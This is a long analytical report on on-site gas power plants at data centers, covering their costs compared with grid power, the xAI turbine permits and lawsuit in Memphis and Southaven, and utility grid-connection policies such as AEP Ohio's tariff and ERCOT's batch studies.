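*The marathon* (2026), a study by the Dutch bank Rabobank, finds that power from piston engines costs about $107 per megawatt-hour over five years, compared with an average US industrial grid price of $86. But more than half of the $107 pays for the plant. When the grid arrives five years later, the owner has already paid that part, and has to compare the grid price only with the cost of the engines' fuel and maintenance.

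### What it costs to keep running

For piston engines, the comparison goes as follows:

1. Going by the Nexus Hubbard gas contract, engines burn about 8.64 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas per megawatt-hour.
2. Rabobank assumes a gas price of $3.50 per million Btu. With 50 cents added for delivery, fuel costs about $35 per megawatt-hour.
3. Maintenance adds roughly $10, for a total of $45.
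4. Assume that grid power costs $65 in Texas and $90 in Virginia, close to what industrial customers there pay on average.
5. The engines then save their owner $20 per megawatt-hour in Texas and $45 in Virginia. At a site that uses 8.76 TWh a year, that is about $175 million or $394 million a year.

A combined-cycle plant burns about a third less gas, so its running cost is about $33. The table's last two columns show how high the price of gas or carbon would have to rise to erase the saving.

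| Plant and state | Running cost per MWh | Saving against the grid | Gas price that ends the saving, per million Btu | Carbon price that ends it, per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engines, Texas | $45 | $20 | $6.40 | $45 |
| Engines, Virginia | $45 | $45 | $9.30 | $100 |
| Combined-cycle, Texas | $33 | $32 | $9.70 | $105 |
| Combined-cycle, Virginia | $33 | $57 | $14.10 | $190 |

With gas at $4, grid power would have to cost less than $45 to beat the engines and less than $33 to beat the combined-cycle plant.

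The table holds the grid price fixed, so the real thresholds for gas and carbon prices are probably higher than it suggests. Gas plants often set the price of power on the grid, so expensive gas or a carbon price that covered all power plants would raise the grid price too. Rissman and Gimon (2026), in *Behind-the-meter data center gas plants will raise US energy bills*, argue that data centers' use of gas will push up energy costs. Even if the grid price didn't change, the gas price would have to rise by about 60% to stop the Texas engines.

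Two studies that include the cost of building a combined-cycle plant reach opposite conclusions about whether on-site gas power is cheaper than the grid. *Techno-Economic Boundary Analysis of Small Modular Reactor Cogeneration for Hyperscale Data Center* (2026) finds that on-site gas would have supplied a Texas data center for 26.7% less than the grid in 2023, when gas was cheap, at $2.63, and Texas power prices were high. Curcio (2026), in *Beyond the Grid*, finds that such a plant generates power for $47 per megawatt-hour, but supplying the complete site costs about $114, compared with $92 from the grid. The $114 includes standby charges, which a utility levies for keeping capacity ready for a customer that mostly supplies itself.

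### Fixed charges, resale and rebuilds

Standby charges weaken the lock-in argument because a data center with a full grid connection owes part of its bill even if it takes no electricity. Running the gas plant saves only the rest. In the example, the Texas engines stop saving money if more than $20 of the $65 is fixed, and the Virginia engines stop saving money if more than $45 of the $90 is fixed.

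Some utilities now require large customers to pay a minimum bill, mainly to discourage speculative applications. These tariffs could also shorten the lives of gas plants, because a data center that kept running on gas would be paying for much of its electricity twice. Long gas supply contracts could have the opposite effect. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) points out that these contracts protect a plant's owner from some of the risk of rising gas prices. They may also require the owner to pay for gas it no longer wants, which is a reason to keep burning it.

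The owner might also recover some of the purchase cost by selling the machines. Suppose the grid arrives after five years and the engines can run for another five before a major rebuild. Running them for those second five years would save $0.9 billion in Texas or $2 billion in Virginia. The plant cost about $5 billion, so the owner would do better to sell if the machines fetched more than about 18% of that price in Texas, or 39% in Virginia. Used machines might well fetch that much while new ones are scarce, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues already see a surge in turbines for sale on the secondary market.

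Engines and aircraft-derived turbines also wear out, and in Rabobank's model both need a major rebuild about every ten years. The average cost of their power since opening falls to somewhere in the $80s per megawatt-hour by year nine, then jumps to about $100 in year ten. That implies a rebuild costs roughly $20 to $25 per megawatt-hour when spread over the following decade, which would wipe out the saving in Texas and about halve it in Virginia. A Texas owner would therefore have a good reason to stop running the plant at around year ten, but a grid connection that took four or five years would arrive long before then.

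Combined-cycle plants have no such natural end. Rabobank finds that the average cost of their power, including the purchase price, falls to about $55 by year 15 and keeps falling until year 30.

### The comparison in Britain

Running an on-site plant could save even more in Britain than in Virginia, even though British generators pay more for gas and also pay for their carbon emissions. At a gas price of £35 per megawatt-hour of heat, more than three times the American price above, a plant that is 40% efficient would spend about £88 on fuel for each megawatt-hour of electricity. Carbon at £60 a tonne would add about £30 and maintenance £8, for a total of about £126. Very large British users were paying about £218 per megawatt-hour for grid power in late 2025.

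The grid would become cheaper only if gas rose to about £72 or carbon to about £245, with the other prices unchanged. Fixed charges would reduce the saving in Britain too. Still, if ministers let "exceptionally strategic" sites use gas as bridge power, they cannot count on prices to shut the turbines down, so they would need to set an end date and enforce it.

### Contracts, permits and designs

Rabobank classifies most of the planned capacity as bridge power. It reports that contracts from suppliers such as VoltaGrid, Enchanted Rock and Scale Microgrids let customers terminate when the grid arrives. Developers have specified the type of machine for about 40 GW of gas capacity, of which 62% is small turbines and engines and 26% is combined-cycle plants. Rabobank takes the small machines as a sign that developers plan to use them temporarily. That is only partly convincing, because developers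 also choose small machines when they can't get large ones in time.

Some projects are meant to last. Microsoft has agreed to buy power from Chevron's plant for 20 years. In Laramie County, Wyoming, a dedicated pipeline will bring 419 million cubic feet of gas a day to Project Jade, a 1.8 GW campus that could grow to 10 GW. Rabobank expects projects like this to rely mainly on their own plants for power for a decade or more. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues agree that most on-site plants are meant to run only until the grid connection arrives, but they report that Meta designed its Ohio campus never to connect to the PJM grid. A plant at such a site would run for as long as the data center needs it.

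American air permits usually limit how much a plant may emit in a year, not how many years it may run, so they seldom determine whether it keeps running after the grid arrives. The operating permit for a large plant typically lasts five years, but the owner can renew it. Shelby County, Tennessee, which includes Memphis, is a partial exception. According to gentic.news, it requires air permits only for generators that stay in place for more than 364 days, so an owner can avoid the permit by removing them before then.

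In Texas, a data center's grid connection may depend on its gas plant. The ERCOT rules that favor sites with their own generation can also cap how much a site draws from the grid. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give the example of a 1,000 MW site that can draw only 100 MW from the grid. Its own plant would have to supply the other 900 MW whenever the site ran at full power, regardless of the price of grid electricity.

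### What happened in Memphis

The best-documented site that started on gas and then joined the grid is xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis. Gentic.news reports that the company installed 35 turbines totaling about 420 MW. It then paid for a substation that supplied 150 MW from the grid.

Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* announced that some turbines would be removed and about half would stay to power a second group of computers. Once a second substation opened, planned for fall 2025, the remaining turbines would become backup. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Removes Gas Turbines From Memphis Data Center After Public Outcry* confirms that some were removed. xAI later obtained permits for 15 turbines.

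The turbines at Colossus 1 did not simply keep running, but cost was probably not the main reason. Residents and environmental groups had accused xAI of running turbines without permits. According to a CNBC documentary summarized in *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35* (Owen, 2026), swings in the computers' power demand were also damaging the turbines. By that account, xAI returned to the grid because running on gas alone had failed, and it kept gas units and batteries as backup.

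xAI also went on using gas elsewhere. Its turbines came from a rental company, Solaris, and SemiAnalysis reported that xAI accounted for 1,140 MW of Solaris' orders. About 240 MW was at Colossus 1. The remaining 900 MW was to go to a joint venture in which xAI would own 49.9%. A company that owns half of its turbines has less reason to send them back than one that only rents them.

Many of the newer turbines supply Colossus 2 from Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. Novaknown's *AI's Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026), citing Scientific American, reports that 69 temporary turbines were operating there in July 2026.

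On November 29 Musk announced a grid connection for Colossus 2 with the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federal power company. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) notes that TVA had not confirmed the size or date, and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW. Two days later Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) described the site as connected.

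It is not yet clear what will happen to the Southaven turbines. But *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Musk as writing that the grid connection would provide almost a gigawatt of "additional power." That suggests he wants to use the grid as well as the turbines.

The chance to run more computers may be a stronger reason to keep the plants running than the saving on electricity. Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* finds that companies report revenue of $9 million to $25 million a year for each megawatt of computing. Replacing a megawatt of gas power with grid power would cost a Texas owner about $175,000 a year. Using both to run twice as many computers could bring in at least fifty times that, although the owner would have to buy the extra computers. As long as power is scarce, a growing site will probably use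 all the power it can get.

### Could the plants leave, stand by or run on cleaner fuel?

One of developers' replies to the lock-in argument is that rented and truck-mounted machines can be removed, as some were at Colossus 1. This limits how long a particular site burns gas, but the machines can then go to another data center, and a rental company has a strong incentive to find them another customer. The climate benefits only if the machines stand idle or replace an equally dirty source of power at the next site.

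Another reply is that the plant can become backup, as at Colossus 1. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that new backup generators cost about $1 million per megawatt, so a 1 GW site that kept its old engines as backup could avoid spending about $1 billion. A plant kept only as backup would burn very little gas.

Backup plants sometimes run when the grid has not failed. During a July 2026 heatwave, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centers to use their backup generators to leave more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

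The law firm Troutman (2026) reports that some off-grid developers have considered keeping their gas plants as the main supply and adding a small grid connection for emergencies only. The data center operator Equinix has used Bloom Energy's fuel cells for ten years and now has more than 100 MW of them, according to POWER's *Bloom Energy and Equinix* (2026). Most fuel cells run on natural gas, so this suggests that companies that find on-site gas useful may expand it instead of phasing it out.

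An owner could also sell power to the grid when prices are high. ERCOT's rules allow sites with their own generation to export any surplus. An engine plant with a running cost of $45 would earn money only when power sold for more than that, so it would burn less gas than one that ran all the time. Selling power this way is plausible in Texas, where prices vary widely from hour to hour, but no former bridge plant is known to have done it.

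The promise of cleaner fuel or carbon capture has the weakest support. Bloom Energy's *Why data centers are turning to onsite power* says its fuel cells can use hydrogen or biogas, and the turbines at the Dublin data center could burn renewable fuel but still burn natural gas. Curcio finds that hydrogen made with electricity at grid prices fails on both cost and carbon. Even if the world invested $1 trillion in hydrogen equipment and ran it on very cheap power, electricity from the hydrogen would cost about 1.9 times as much as grid power. An owner that would not pay extra to switch from gas to the grid is unlikely to pay nearly twice the grid price for hydrogen power.

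## Local air pollution and the permits that govern it

A gas turbine with a good catalyst in its exhaust can emit less than a tenth as much nitrogen oxide as one without. Air quality near a data center therefore depends heavily on which machines the developer installs and whether regulators require catalysts. American regulators usually require them for the largest plants, but smaller plants and temporary turbines often get a lighter review or none. A federal court in Mississippi is now considering whether xAI needed permits for dozens of temporary turbines.

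### What the plants emit

Nitrogen oxides form when the heat of a flame makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine. They irritate the airways and can worsen asthma and bronchitis. In sunlight they also react with other gases to form ozone, the main ingredient of smog.

Fine particles travel deep into the lungs, and long-term exposure raises the risk of heart disease, lung disease and early death. Formaldehyde, which can cause cancer, forms when gas burns incompletely. Piston engines without catalysts emit far more of it than turbines do, so catalysts matter more as developers switch to engines.

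Formaldehyde and particles emitted directly from the stack thin out as the exhaust spreads, so people close to a plant face the highest concentrations. In Abilene, Texas, the power plant for OpenAI's Stargate campus is about 500 yards from a home, according to The Texas Tribune. Far fewer people probably live near Amazon's remote site in Pecos County. Distance gives less protection from ozone and particles that form later in the air, which can travel hundreds of miles. *Stratos Data Center Will Emit Air Pollution that's Linked to Premature Deaths* (Walke, 2026), written for the Natural Resources Defense Council, describes modeling that found a planned Utah project would harm health in several states downwind.

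### What exhaust controls achieve

Manufacturers limit nitrogen oxides by mixing the gas with extra air before it burns, which keeps the flame cooler. A developer can reduce them further with selective catalytic reduction, which sprays ammonia into the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst, turning most of the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. A second catalyst can remove much of the formaldehyde, but neither catalyst does much to reduce fine particles.

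For a plant that generates 1 GW all year from simple-cycle turbines, the difference works out as follows:

1. At 35% efficiency, the turbines burn about 85 trillion Btu of gas a year.
2. Each part per million (ppm) of nitrogen oxides in the exhaust, measured at the standard oxygen level, adds about 0.0037 pounds per million Btu.
3. At 25 ppm, the plant emits about 3,900 short tons a year. At 2 ppm, it emits about 310.

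The last column of the table shows how large a plant could be before it emitted 250 tons a year, an important threshold in US permits.

| Controls | Nitrogen oxides in the exhaust | Yearly emissions from 1 GW | Plant size that emits 250 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooler flame, typical | 25 ppm | 3,900 tons | About 65 MW |
| Cooler flame, among the best | 9 ppm | 1,400 tons | About 180 MW |
| Catalytic reduction | 2 ppm | 310 tons | About 800 MW |

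Bird and colleagues estimate that the 74 planned plants in their count could emit 44,281 tons of nitrogen oxides and 32,684 tons of fine particles a year. The nitrogen oxide total averages about 310 tons per gigawatt, so either most of these plants would have catalysts or the total leaves out plants whose developers have not yet published emissions figures.

### When a plant needs a major permit

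The federal Clean Air Act requires a "major source" of pollution to get a more demanding permit before construction. The threshold for most simple-cycle plants is 250 tons a year of any one regulated pollutant, the figure in DeSmog's *In Texas, AI Gold Rush Helps Spur Demand*. It is 100 tons for large combined-cycle plants, and even lower in some cities with bad air. Regulators count what a plant could emit if it ran all year, unless the developer accepts a binding limit.

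The developer of a major source must use the best available controls, model the plant's effect on the surrounding air and give the public a chance to comment. Minor sources get a quicker review.

Building in stages can keep a project out of the major category. A plant that would emit 400 tons of nitrogen oxides is a major source if the developer applies for all of it at once. But if the developer gets a permit for 200 tons and later applies to add another 200, neither application reaches the threshold. This works only once, because the site is then a major source and an expansion of just 40 tons would need the full review. Federal rules also forbid splitting a single project to avoid review, but regulators have to decide what counts as a single project, which is hard for a campus that grows whenever a new tenant signs.

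Texas regulators have let some data centers start with the kind of minor permit dry cleaners use, according to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used*. Kathryn Guerra, who worked at the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality before joining Public Citizen, told the outlet that the agency grants these permits very quickly and "often without the public knowing."

Stargate's first minor-source permits covered 10 gas turbines and 62 diesel generators. The advocacy group EDF says these machines may emit more than 1,000 tons of harmful pollutants a year. That could still be legal for a minor source, because the threshold applies to each pollutant separately and five pollutants at 210 tons each would total 1,050, but it would leave very little room for error. The Environmental Integrity Project found that some developers of other large Texas gas plants understated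 their emissions and so avoided much of the major-source review, Inside Climate News reported in *Developers Propose More Than 100 New Gas Power Plants in Texas*.

Texas can also issue large permits quickly. TCEQ approved the permit for Amazon's Pecos County plant in about five months, and a plant that large could not plausibly have stayed under 250 tons. *The Great Power Secession* (Hester 2026) reports that in February the agency approved the country's second-largest permit, for another developer. If a full review takes months rather than years, developers have a weaker case for starting with minor permits.

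### Federal changes in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that developers could begin work on non-emitting parts of a site before they had an air permit. This saves time but puts pressure on regulators, who may have to decide on a plant's permit after its owner has spent heavily on the site.

In January 2026 the EPA finalized new nitrogen oxide limits for turbines. Only large turbines that run for much of the year need catalysts to meet them, and most others can comply with a cooler flame. The 2024 draft would have required catalysts on many more turbines. The final rule also sets looser limits for temporary turbines that stay at a site for up to two years. These limits are national minimum standards, and the permit for a major source can be much stricter.

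Britain and the EU limit new turbines that burn between 1 and 50 MW of gas to 50 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per cubic meter of exhaust, or about 25 ppm. Larger plants usually face tighter limits.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis

xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, began running trailer-mounted turbines at Colossus 1 in 2024 without an air permit. The company said it was complying with the law, and the Shelby County health department took the view that the county's 364-day exemption for temporary generators covered them. Opponents replied that a county exemption could not override the Clean Air Act. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the civil rights group NAACP, estimated that the 35 turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, several times the major-source threshold.

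In July 2025 the county approved a permit for 15 turbines fitted with catalysts and totaling 247 MW. The permit limits their emissions to 87 tons of nitrogen oxides and 9.8 tons of formaldehyde a year, just below the 10 tons of formaldehyde that would make the site a major source of hazardous pollutants.

Catalysts could explain much of the difference between the two sides' figures. The permit works out at about 350 tons of nitrogen oxides per gigawatt, close to the table's figure for turbines with catalysts. The law center's estimate works out at 2,900 to 4,800 tons per gigawatt, roughly what turbines emit without them. xAI can fairly cite the permitted turbines as an example of modern controls, but they do not show that the earlier turbines were clean.

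Air measurements have not established how much pollution residents were exposed to. A contractor for the city tested the air at three places over two days in June 2025 and found no pollutant at a dangerous level, but it did not measure ozone. University of Tennessee researchers used satellite data and found that peak nitrogen dioxide near the site was 79% higher than before xAI arrived. Two days of tests can easily miss the worst conditions, and a higher peak is weak evidence of what people breathe on an average day. The neighborhoods closest to Colossus 1 have no permanent monitors that could supply the missing data.

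### Southaven and the NAACP's lawsuit

Across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, state regulators treated xAI's trailer-mounted turbines as mobile equipment that could run for up to a year without a permit. In March 2026 they approved a permit for 41 permanent turbines, but the temporary ones supplying Colossus 2 were still running in July.

The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 under a part of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens enforce it. The suit accuses the company of unlawfully installing and running dozens of turbines, according to Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit*. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* puts the alleged emissions at more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. That much nitrogen oxide would equal 11% of Bird and colleagues' total for all 74 planned plants.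 These are probably the amounts the turbines could emit if they ran nonstop, so actual emissions may be lower.

The Trump administration sided with xAI and tried to have the case dismissed. A judge refused in October, according to Planetizen's *Trump does not have free reign to dismiss Clean Air Act violations* (2026). In *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, calls citizen suits an essential backstop when regulators fail to act. The Justice Department has since filed a claim against the NAACP, asking for a declaration that the department can end the suit, according to Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026).

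On October 30 Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) summarizes her three main findings:

- The NAACP has the right to sue under the Clean Air Act.
- The turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan.
- Citizen suits of this kind do not violate the Constitution.

The second finding matters most for other data centers. Brown has not decided whether xAI broke the law, but the company will now struggle to argue that its turbines needed no permit because they were on trailers. xAI has asked a federal appeals court for a pause and told it that the US military relies on the company's Grok model for targeting.

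The Star reports that Laura Thoms of Earthjustice told AFP she was concerned a loss would embolden data centers across the country. A win would have less reach than her concern suggests, at least at first, because a district court's ruling does not bind judges elsewhere and Brown relied partly on Mississippi's own plan. Developers who rent turbines for a year or two would still have a good reason to apply for permits first.

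### The 136% projection for Texas

In October 2026 the Houston Advanced Research Center (HARC), a research nonprofit, published a widely quoted projection that data centers could raise nitrogen oxide emissions in Texas by 136% by 2031. HARC compared four ways of powering the data centers against a scenario in which nobody builds them.

News reports disagree about which of the four scenarios produces the 136% increase. *Map shows Texas data center boom as pollution warning issued* (Greenwood, 2026) attributes it to data centers that take all their power from the grid, with the fuel mix HARC expects. The Gilmer Mirror (2026), in *Texas data center boom could erase decades of progress on air quality*, links it to gas plants. Greenwood is almost certainly right, because the Gilmer Mirror article also gives a much larger increase, nearly 400%, for on-site gas. The original version, *Texas data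 centers could undo years of progress on air pollution* (Martinez, 2026), gives a 35% increase for the cleanest scenario, in which data centers combine grid power with their own wind and solar.

The percentages also appear to cover only power generation, not cars and factories. HARC found that nitrogen oxide emissions from Texas power plants fell by 67% between 2002 and 2024. A 136% increase from the 2024 level would bring them to 78% of the 2002 level, which is consistent with HARC's comparison with 2004.

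HARC must be assuming very high data center demand. If data centers use the same mix of power as other Texas customers, a 136% rise in emissions means they consume 1.36 times as much electricity as all those customers together. ERCOT now supplies a little under 500 TWh a year, so data centers would use at least 650 TWh, or an average of about 75 GW. *Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (2025) reports that utilities' plans could add 78 GW of data center demand by 2030, but only 39 GW after adjusting for how many such plans materialize. With half the demand, emissions would rise by about 68%.

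HARC's figure for on-site gas depends on the exhaust controls as well. The increase for on-site gas is almost three times the increase for grid power, so HARC apparently assumes plants with weak controls. A simple-cycle plant with catalysts emits about 0.07 pounds of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, while power from the Texas grid, some of it from coal, averages roughly half a pound. A well-controlled gas plant could therefore cause less of this pollution than a grid connection, although people near the plant would breathe more of it. Carlos Gamarra, whose team produced the scenarios, doubts that developers will choose such plants because those in a hurry "don't always pick the cleanest version."

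### Would gas replace diesel?

Most data centers keep diesel generators for power failures, and diesel engines emit more nitrogen oxides per unit of electricity than gas turbines do. Developers can argue that a gas plant with enough spare machines makes the diesel generators unnecessary.

The benefit would be small over a year because backup generators seldom run. Routine testing at a typical Texas data center emits about 12 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year, according to *Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas*, while a 1 GW gas plant would emit about 310 tons even with catalysts. Since 2024, Texas has approved more than 2,100 backup generators at 38 data centers and allowed them to emit nearly 2,500 tons a year, according to EDF, citing Floodlight. The 32 gas plants planned for Texas data centers could emit 20,000 tons, The Texas Tribune (2026) reports.

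Replacing diesel generators with gas plants could matter more during a heatwave, when ozone is often at its worst and many data centers may have to run their generators at once to relieve the grid. But a gas plant does not always replace the diesel generators, and Stargate's first permits in Abilene allowed both.

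## Which grid connection policies could reduce the need for on-site gas

Flexible connections, which give a data center grid power sooner if it agrees to cut its use when supply is tight, could probably replace more on-site gas than any other connection policy. Making developers risk money to stay in the queue has the best results so far, but they show only that queues got shorter, not that data centers connected earlier. BloombergNEF reviewed seven types of policy and found most too new to judge by their effect on waiting times or emissions.

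A grid connection policy can reduce on-site gas only if it changes what developers choose to build. In Northern Virginia, a data center with its own piston engines could open about two to three years before one that waits for Dominion's grid connection. If that wait were six months shorter, most developers would still have a reason to order engines. A 30-month wait would reduce the head start to about a year, which is too short to justify buying a plant, though some developers might rent one.

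### Minimum maturity requirements

Under a minimum maturity requirement, a utility studies an application only after the developer shows that the project is reasonably advanced, for instance by proving control of the land. BloombergNEF finds these rules simple to introduce and easy for credible developers to meet. They are becoming universal, but there is little evidence that strict ones speed up connections.

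Dominion has requirements of this kind, yet its data center pipeline grew by about 17% between July 2025 and October 2026. It might have grown faster without them. But a requirement to control a site can cost little to meet. In Ohio, for example, an option to buy the land is enough.

### Ohio's tariff for data centers

Financial commitments have stronger evidence behind them. BloombergNEF's main example is Ohio Power, whose tariff for large customers cut its pipeline from more than 30 GW to 13 GW. The company trades as AEP Ohio, and the tariff took effect in July 2025. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* sets these terms for new data centers of 25 MW or more:

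- The developer pays $10,000 to $100,000 for a study of its site.
- It signs a contract that lasts eight years after a ramp-up period of up to four years.
- It pays for at least 85% of its contracted capacity at most large sites, even if it uses less.
- It posts collateral worth half of its minimum charges for the whole contract, unless it has a strong credit rating and plenty of cash.
- It can leave early only after the fifth year of full service, by paying another three years of minimum charges.

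Developers requested studies for the 13 GW of capacity. They signed contracts for less than half of it, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* (2026).

| Stage | Data center capacity |
|---|---|
| Interest before the tariff | More than 30 GW |
| Formal study requests under the tariff | 13.0 GW at 36 sites |
| Contracts signed under the tariff by February 2026 | 5.6 GW |
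| Contracts signed before the tariff | 12.2 GW |
| All signed contracts | 17.9 GW |

The largest drop came when developers had risked almost no money. Even at the top rate, the study fees for all 36 sites would total only $3.6 million. But developers already knew the contract terms, so the later commitments probably deterred more of them than the fee did.

Ohio's manufacturers dispute how much the tariff achieved. The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) quotes Ryan Augsburger, the head of their association, as saying that AEP Ohio had used the 30 GW figure in the media but "never used" it as a planning forecast. If he is right, the tariff removed projects that planners were already ignoring. AEP Ohio says it will now use the lower figure in PJM's transmission planning. The manufacturers have challenged the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court, partly because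 it singles out one industry.

### Why a shorter queue does not prove faster connections

Removing speculative projects saves engineers' time and improves forecasts, but utilities still need transformers and power lines to connect the remaining projects. AEP Ohio aims to finish a study within 60 days even for a site that needs regional transmission upgrades, but its estimate of when that site will get power depends on factors outside its control. The company has signed contracts for 17.9 GW in a territory whose peak demand has recently been between 8 and 10.5 GW, so it has a lot left to build.

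Better evidence would come from comparing the time from application to first power at similar sites before and after the tariff. Projects that signed under it should enter service by 2030, so most of the data for that comparison is years away. The tariff did allow AEP Ohio to end its 2023 moratorium on new data centers, which is probably the tariff's clearest benefit for speed so far.

A shorter queue does not prove that developers need less gas. A company that leaves because it cannot post collateral probably cannot finance a power plant either. But a rich company that leaves because it dislikes the 12-year commitment could build its own plant, and AEP Ohio would still count it as a speculative project that dropped out. The minimum bill does at least give companies that stay a reason to switch off a gas plant once they are connected to the grid.

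### Competitive selection and special zones

Where capacity is scarce, some governments and grid operators choose among applicants instead of serving them in order. BloombergNEF finds that they reward different things:

| Market | What counts most |
|---|---|
| Singapore | National strategic objectives |
| Spain | Sustainability |
| Germany | Project maturity and technical readiness |
| France | Price is among the criteria in a tender for sites |

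Électricité de France, the state-owned power company, runs the French tender. The clearest result comes from Singapore, where the government awarded about 80 MW to four applicants in 2023 after a pause on new data centers. This gave them a way to connect to the grid, but 80 MW is less than a tenth of what a single large American campus may request.

Competition for grid capacity can change who gets it without creating more. To prevent as much on-site gas as possible, a grid operator would have to favor projects that would otherwise burn it. Spain's sustainability ranking may instead favor companies that would have avoided gas anyway. Selling capacity to the highest bidder might prevent more gas plants, because the companies willing to pay most for early grid power are often the ones that could afford to build a plant.

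Governments can create special zones near spare grid capacity and speed up permits for projects there. Britain's AI Growth Zones are an example, but HSF Kramer (2026) reports that unviable projects elsewhere in the queue are holding back the data centers planned for those zones. A fast permit does little good if another developer has already reserved the power. The UK government therefore plans to let strategically important projects move ahead of less developed ones.

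### Joint studies in Texas

Suppose three data centers apply to connect to a power line that has capacity for only one. If engineers study each site alone, all three may appear to fit. Once the first developer signs, the studies for the other two are out of date. If engineers study the sites together, they can divide the available capacity among the three and identify one upgrade that serves them all.

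ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) gives this as the purpose of Batch Zero, the first joint study of large customers in Texas. The process also filters applicants by readiness, since they must already have made enough progress on their studies and financial commitments. *ERCOT Large Load* (Haubert, 2026) reports an estimate by the data company Enverus that 55 projects totaling 21.7 GW would qualify and 62 projects totaling 37 GW would have to wait for a later batch. The 21.7 GW is about 5% of the 438 GW that customers had requested by then.

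ERCOT's batch study process has not produced results yet. According to LLI Radar's *PGRR145 / NPRR1325 · the batch study process* (2026), ERCOT is due to allocate capacity on April 9, 2027. A developer that signs an agreement and makes the required financial commitments will not lose its capacity in later studies. This certainty could matter as much as speed, because a developer with a firm date can decide whether it needs a gas plant for one year or five.

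### Bring-your-own-generation

Under a bring-your-own-generation rule, a data center gets faster access to the grid by paying for new power plants that offset its demand. Such a rule addresses a shortage of generation, which is PJM's main problem. In January 2026, PJM proposed faster connections for data centers that supply their own power or use less in extreme conditions, according to Energy Connects' *Largest US Power Grid Unveils Backup Plan for Reliability*.

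The effect on the climate depends on which plants qualify. BloombergNEF finds that data centers in many US regions can simply invest in new gas plants that feed the grid. It expects Ireland's rules to encourage gas as well, but developers there must match 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable energy.

The table compares these arrangements for a data center that draws a constant 1 GW, or 8.76 TWh a year. It uses the Environmental Integrity Project's emissions intensities and assumes that every unit of new renewable power in Ireland replaces one from an efficient gas plant.

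| Source of power | Net emissions a year |
|---|---|
| On-site simple-cycle turbines | 5.3 million tonnes |
| On-site piston engines | 3.9 million tonnes |
| New combined-cycle plant on the grid | 3.4 million tonnes |
| The same plant, with renewables matching 80% of demand | 0.7 million tonnes |

Moving from engines to a gas plant on the grid would cut emissions by only about 11%. In the best case, the Irish rule could cut them by more than 80%. Developers can match their demand with renewable power over a year rather than hour by hour, so a wind farm may produce a surplus on a windy night and nothing on a calm evening when the gas plant is running. If the grid has to turn wind farms off during the surplus, the new ones replace less gas.

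A combined-cycle plant also takes four to six years to build, so bring-your-own-generation saves time only if the grid operator connects the data center before the new plant is ready, or if the developer pays for a power source that can be built faster.

### Flexible connections and the Duke estimate

In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new demand could use the grid capacity that sits idle outside peak hours. They worked as follows:

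1. They collected hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas, which together cover about 95% of US peak demand.
2. They treated each area's highest summer and winter demand in those years as the most it could safely serve.
3. They added the same amount of new demand to every hour, and cut it back whenever the total went above that limit.
4. They raised the new demand until the cuts reached a chosen share of the electricity it would otherwise have used in a year.

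| Share of yearly use given up | New demand the grid could take | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

Giving up 0.25% of a year's electricity is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours, or cutting use by an average of about a quarter over 85 hours. The 76 GW is roughly half of the 147 GW of growth that BloombergNEF expects in US data centers by 2035.

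For a developer, cuts of this size look cheap. A company that earns $11 billion a year from renting out 1 GW of computers would lose about $28 million by giving up 0.25% of that revenue. Its own gas plant would cost it $350 million a year more than grid power, even if the plant ran for 15 years. The comparison somewhat understates the cost of the cuts, because a customer who has paid for uninterrupted computing may demand compensation or leave, but the difference between the two figures is large.

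Energy Innovation, a climate policy think tank, argues that flexible demand, together with clean power, efficiency and better transmission technology, could make a rush to build unnecessary.

### How much of the 76 GW is usable

The Duke estimate leaves out bottlenecks on power lines. A region can have spare generating capacity but be unable to deliver the power to a cluster of data centers, such as the one in Northern Virginia. The 76 GW is therefore better read as an estimate of available generation, and the data center load that could connect may be smaller.

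The limit in the second step is also less safe than it looks. PJM met a peak of 165.6 GW in 2006, but on July 2, 2026, it declared an emergency while serving about 162 GW. *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors* (Hanson, 2026) reports that power plants totaling 18.1 GW had broken down, compared with a normal 12.8 GW for the season. Running plants for more of the year would also leave less time to maintain them.

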